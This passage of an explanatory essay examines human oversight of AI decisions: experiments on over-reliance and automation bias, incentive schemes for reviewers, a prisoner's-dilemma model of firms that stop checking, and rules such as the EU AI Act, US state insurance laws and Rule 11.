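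How much a person adds also depends on whether she knows things the AI does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people treat the AI's evidence as more independent of their own than it is. In this model, when the person's evidence and the AI's overlap heavily, the AI should decide alone as soon as it is more accurate than the person. When the overlap is moderate, the AI should decide alone only if it is more accurate by some margin.

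Higher accuracy can come with less human control, because nobody looks at the cases the AI decides. If the cases change, the AI may stay just as confident while making more mistakes, so people would still have to redo a random sample of the automated cases.

### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Asking people for their own answer first is meant to interrupt the habit of approving whatever the AI proposes. In a second experiment with the alien patients, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 people to work with or without timers. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, while others saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

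| | Advice shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong or second-best advice, no timers | 41% | 36% |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice, with timers | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per patient, no timers | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per patient, with timers | 41 | 55 |
| Accuracy score, with timers | 74% | 76% |

Without timers, none of the differences was statistically significant. Under time pressure, answering first clearly reduced over-reliance, but it took a third longer per patient and did not clearly improve accuracy. An emergency department might find the delay too long. Other research reviewed in the paper found that when people answer first, time pressure can raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and when the pressure begins.

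The measure also suits some people better than others. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In a group that got a mixture of early advice, late advice and no advice, the half who over-relied less did better than either the AI or people alone, while the other half did not. The researchers suggest showing over-reliers the advice later to slow them down. But earlier work found that such measures most help people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the people who most need them. Experts who have already worked out an answer may also pay less attention to good advice.

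Withholding advice on some cases could make people over-rely on the advice they do get. When there were no timers, people who got early advice on only some patients over-relied on it more than people who always got it.

Planted test errors also affect habit, by giving the reviewer something to find. Suppose the AI errs only 2% of the time. An 8-minute check saves the service agent an average of 3.2 minutes, so she skips it. If her manager plants errors in another 5% of replies, and missing one is as bad for her as missing a real one, a check saves about 11 minutes and she should resume checking. The manager has to stop any missed test errors before they reach customers, and should tell her that some errors are planted, or she may conclude that the AI is much worse than it is and stop using it.

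### Rewards and written reasons

For an agent who bears a fifth of the loss from an error, a check takes 8 minutes and saves her 3.2 on average. A reward for each justified override could make checking worthwhile for her, but it would have to be worth more than an hour of her time. Over 100 complaints, she would catch 8 errors and earn rewards worth about 480 minutes, while the shop and its customers would avoid 1,280 minutes of losses.

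To reward her only for justified overrides, the shop needs somebody else to judge the cases she overrides. If it rewarded every override, she would also be paid for rejecting the AI's 90 correct answers. Even if the overrides were judged well, she would earn nothing for accepting good advice, so it would be safer to pay her for accuracy on a random sample of all her cases.

Many organisations could also remove the penalty for overriding the AI. Suppose an agent loses 40 minutes whenever she accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one, and has to spend 10 minutes writing a reason for each override. She will then accept the AI's answer unless she is more than 62.5% sure it is wrong. If she also has to spend 10 minutes explaining each acceptance, the threshold returns to 50%.

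Explaining every decision would take 1,000 minutes per 100 complaints. The shop could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of complaints, whatever she decides. She might still paste in the same sentence each time, so somebody would need to read the reasons.

Publishing how often each person follows the AI could lead staff to aim for the rate their boss seems to want. In Almog's experiment, freelancers accepted less of the AI's good advice when an evaluator could see how often they switched to its answer. At a company that penalises overrides, the same information could make people reject too little of the AI's advice. Managers could instead publish how many good and bad AI answers each person accepted, using cases that someone else has judged.

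### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a person has the final say over AI advice. At a German savings bank, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans and recommended whether customers should invest in them. The bankers answered on their own first, then saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, and could earn €10 for a correct answer. The experiment therefore combined several measures against over-reliance.

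The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since there were only two possible recommendations, every disagreement either corrected an AI mistake or introduced a new one. Based on the averages, roughly 36 of about 81 disagreements corrected the AI and 45 introduced mistakes.

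Customers nevertheless trusted the advice more when a banker had taken part. The researchers offered 130 customers ten loans each, with advice labelled as coming from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with an AI than from the AI alone. On the four loans for which both gave identical advice, decisions matched it 79% of the time when it came from the banker with an AI and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Not mentioning the AI's part in the banker's advice made no clear difference.

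An online follow-up experiment linked the effect to emotional trust, especially among people who felt unsure, rather than to a belief that the banker made the advice more accurate. In the bank, customers who followed the advice more also earned more, because most of it was good. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could also lead customers to follow poor advice. Giving a person the final say can therefore do harm if it doesn't improve decisions, because customers who believe a person has checked the advice may question it less.

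### Overseers and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

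Some professionals decided alone, while others got recommendations from one of two AIs. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told these professionals which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI no less than others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their decisions as much with either AI as without one.

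Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They used too little of its useful advice, and its bias still affected their choices. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Pay may explain part of this, because the professionals earned nothing for being fair. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how decisions turned out, neither of which is provided by a legal duty to have a person oversee the AI.

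### One measure for everyone

A measure that restrains over-reliance can make under-reliance worse. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 AI proposals, of which 80 are right. One accepts nearly everything and the other is suspicious. Their manager then warns both that the AI makes mistakes, with these invented results:

| | Trusting reviewer, before → after | Suspicious reviewer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
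| Wrong proposals accepted | 12 → 8 | 4 → 3 |
| Right proposals rejected | 4 → 6 | 24 → 32 |
| Total mistakes | 16 → 14 | 28 → 35 |

The warning reduces the trusting reviewer's mistakes but increases the suspicious reviewer's by more, so their combined mistakes rise from 44 to 49. A manager who counts only the wrong proposals accepted would see that number fall from 16 to 11 and might repeat the warning every month.

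Testing each reviewer on a mix of right and wrong proposals would show who needs which measure, but the test should resemble a normal working day. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people's over-reliance in an opening block with timers predicted how they behaved for the rest of the session. Over-reliance in an opening block without timers did not predict later behaviour, although that comparison covered only 41 people. An untimed test could therefore lead to the wrong measure for a reviewer who normally works under time pressure.

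## Rules that bind every competitor

A manager who knows that checking AI answers protects her customers may still stop checking, because a rival that has stopped can charge less. Training her staff or buying them a better screen for reviewing drafts doesn't remove the rival's price advantage. A law can remove it by requiring every competitor to keep checking, or by making each one pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

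### Two shops

Suppose two shops sell the same lamps, and each uses an AI to answer 100 complaints a week, of which it gets 10 wrong. Checking every reply takes 800 minutes, or €400 of staff time, and catches 8 of the 10 errors. Each error that reaches a customer does €300 of harm, but the shop bears only €20 of it.

A shop that stops checking loses €160 a week from the extra errors. It passes the €400 saving on in lower prices, which wins it €300 of profit from the other shop, unless that shop has cut its prices too. If each shop earns €1,000 a week when both check, their weekly profits (first shop / second shop) are:

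| | Second shop checks | Second shop stops |
|---|---|---|
| First shop checks | €1,000 / €1,000 | €700 / €1,140 |
| First shop stops | €1,140 / €700 | €840 / €840 |

Each shop earns €140 more by stopping, whatever the other does. So both stop and earn €840, although each would earn €1,000 if neither stopped. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The customers lose even more, because each shop's customers save €400 in prices but bear €2,240 of harm.

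Training doesn't change the outcome. Even if staff learned to catch all 10 errors, a shop that stopped checking would lose €200 instead of €160, which is still less than the €300 it stands to win. A faster interface could change the outcome, because it reduces what a rival saves by stopping checks. But if the profit at stake shrinks in proportion, a check would have to take less than about 4.3 minutes, compared with 8 now.

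An enforced rule that both shops must check leaves only the top left cell. If an inspector catches an offender in one week out of 20, the fine has to exceed €2,800 to outweigh the €140 gain from not checking. Liability works without an inspector, because a shop that has to pay more than €37.50 for each error no longer gains by skipping checks.

A rule that requires only a person's approval achieves almost nothing. Clicking "approve" 100 times, at ten seconds a click, costs about €8 in staff time. Both shops would comply, catch no errors and earn about €832.

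The table doesn't describe every market. If customers could see which shop checks, and a shop that stopped would lose more than €140 a week in profit as customers left, neither shop would stop. Two shops that can observe each other might also keep checking, because the first to stop would gain €140 a week only until the other followed. If the AI erred in only 0.5% of cases, checking would cost €400 and prevent only €120 of harm, so everyone together would be better off without the checking.

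### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A chatbot that refunds customers for broken lamps would not normally count as high-risk. The Act divides the duty of oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

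The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is running. The provider must enable them to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

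The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system.

These duties require much more than a signature. In the checking rule, competence raises the share of errors a reviewer catches, and authority lowers the penalty for an override. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court or regulator might read "support" to include time. Until one does, two banks could both claim to comply while competing to give their reviewers less time.

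Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives the provider the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls workload, one cause of that bias. They argue that deployers should share the duty. The duty will also be hard to enforce, since awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves over-reliance. They suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention.

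Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will only notify overseers that the bias exists. A notice may not help, since the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues studied followed a discriminatory AI even when warned.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the GDPR test depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while the AI Act test depends on whether that person could oversee it effectively. But the EU's highest court has read the GDPR more strictly than its wording suggests. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a decision can count as automated if a lender relies decisively on a computed score, even when a person has the power to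 decide otherwise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority, not just formal authority.

The high-risk duties in the AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow the standards can presume they comply, but by October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Because the duties do not apply yet, nobody can say how Article 14 affects the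 way people check AI decisions.

### Insurance denials in American states

State laws on health insurance have moved faster. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises three from 2025:

- Arizona requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it, and forbids denials that rest solely on any other source.
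- Maryland requires AI tools to take account of the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and opens the tools to state inspection and audit.
- Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity.

"Sole basis" is the weakest of these tests, because an insurer whose doctors sign refusals in batches could argue that each signature was a second basis. Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy because the doctor must have reviewed the claim, though even Arizona sets no minimum review time. Arizona's wording also covers sources other than AI. A law limited to AI might not reach the software behind Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, which Cigna described as a simple sorting tool.

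Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and all of them prohibit an algorithm from making the final decision to refuse coverage. The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026, it began a Medicare pilot in six states, including Arizona, that uses private technology companies to help decide on coverage, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026).

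The state laws are too new for good evidence of their effects. Maryland's insurers must report each quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a doctor read the file. Researchers could learn more by comparing refusals and successful appeals in states where a law has taken effect with those in states where it has not. Washington's law took effect in June 2026, Colorado's starts in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028.

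### What a lawyer's signature means

American courts mostly rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is older than AI. Under this rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers because they had not done what their signatures certified, and he made their firm jointly liable. He did not object to lawyers using AI.

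The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) similarly holds that lawyers remain responsible for work they do with AI, that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task, and that managers must set policies for their firms. Some judges have also required lawyers to certify that a person checked any text an AI drafted. This mostly duplicates the signature lawyers already put on their filings, though it may alert those who don't know that chatbots invent cases.

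A signature is a stronger safeguard in court than on an insurance denial, because the other side gains by finding a mistake and can look up a citation in minutes. But it is unusually easy to prove that a case was invented. If the AI leaves out the one precedent that would have won the case, the client may never know. Some lawyers still file invented citations despite the threat of penalties, and a list of those cases can't show how many other lawyers the threat has deterred.

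### Green's criticism

Oversight rules may do harm if people can't do what the rules expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

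Green found little evidence that any of these protects people. Officials follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. The task itself is also odd, since an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

The second part of the criticism is that such rules make bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computed risk score when sentencing, so long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and that if it does change them, it needs to be good enough to do so.

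Oversight rules can also shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose the system.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, takes the criticism further. An officer can check a face match against what else she knows about a case. But when a general-purpose AI does the analysis itself, checking it takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. The study concludes that police can get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax oversight. This seems too strong as a general rule. In the complaint example, the AI saves 18 minutes and checking its work takes only 8. The conclusion is more convincing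 for an AI summary of 500 pages of evidence, because someone may have to read all 500 to find out what is missing.

Some of Green's critics accept most of the evidence but dispute what follows from it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that current rules rest on doubtful assumptions about human judgement, but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that the neglected question is when oversight is effective. Averages can't answer that question because they hide differences between individuals. In the bail study, about a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a rule that put such people in charge of overrides might work well. Green also considers it an open question to what extent better design could improve oversight.

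Another reply is that the law now requires effective oversight, and a rubber stamp does not meet that duty. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that someone who monitors a system and can step in may oversee it better than someone who clicks "approve" on every case. This reply answers Green's complaint about empty wording, but it doesn't show that people can do what the new wording requires.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain approval after public review. For the AI Act, researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine proposed randomised trials to show that human oversight works in each high-risk use. Laux and Ruschemeier expect legislators to be reluctant to accept the expense. But a trial like the workplace experiments with planted errors would cost little compared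 with a system that decides thousands of loans, and one trial could serve many banks that use the same system.

### Which rule for which cause

A minimum review time helps when reviewers are overloaded or competition pushes firms to rush, because no firm can then gain by hurrying its reviewers. Time stamps make the rule fairly easy to enforce, though they show only that a file was open. The rule doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise an error, and it wastes time where the AI is nearly always right.

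Requiring firms to publish results suits markets where customers would pay for checking if they could see it. Override rates alone would mislead customers, so firms should also have to publish results from planted-error tests and random samples of closed cases. An outsider has to run both, or firms will plant obvious errors.

Where most of the harm falls on other people, liability is the natural remedy, and it should fall on the firm. If a shop allows five minutes per complaint, a service agent can't do an eight-minute check, however heavily a court would punish her for skipping it, but the shop can hire another agent to make time for it.

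But liability fails when errors stay hidden. If each error does €300 of harm and only one in 500 comes to light, a shop would have to pay €150,000 for that one to cover the harm from all 500. A court is unlikely to award that much for a broken lamp, so hidden errors require audits.

Limits on delegation make most sense where mistakes are serious and irreversible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. It recommends requiring approval only for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, while people monitor the rest and step in when something looks wrong. Such a limit also keeps some people practiced at making these decisions. But it has to specify what the person must do, or token human involvement will satisfy it, as with bans on "solely" automated decisions.

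Rules like these are a poor remedy for overconfidence or lack of skill, which vary from one reviewer to the next. A regulator can require an employer to test its reviewers, but the employer still has to train those who fail.

### A rule for every country

Governments may face the shops' problem too, if each fears that slowing down alone would only help its rivals. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

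- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but there are no binding terms so far. The proposal is mainly about the most advanced models, especially those that might improve themselves without human direction, so it wouldn't settle questions such as whether an insurer's doctor reads a file. Its third guardrail, on verification, matters most for competition, because a country that can't check what others are doing has little reason to trust their promises.

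### Slower adoption and foreign rivals

Critics object that rules of this kind hold back useful technology. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problem. In the United States, a December 2025 executive order against most state AI rules referred to "a race with adversaries for supremacy", according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*.

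Whether a rule gives foreign rivals an advantage depends on what it covers. The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, so they gain no advantage there, though European firms may still be at a disadvantage when they sell elsewhere. An insurer can't escape Arizona's law by moving its head office. Concern about foreign rivals is more justified for AI developers, which compete worldwide, than for firms like those in the twelve-country experiment, which responded mainly to domestic rivals.

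Slower adoption is a real drawback, and it grows as AI improves if the rule stays the same. In the complaint example, the harm a check prevents exceeds its cost only while the AI errs in more than about 1.7% of cases. A regulator could let a firm drop the check once an independent sample showed a lower error rate. About 180 randomly chosen cases without an error would be enough for 95% confidence. The firm would need a new sample after every major update, because the old one didn't test the new version.
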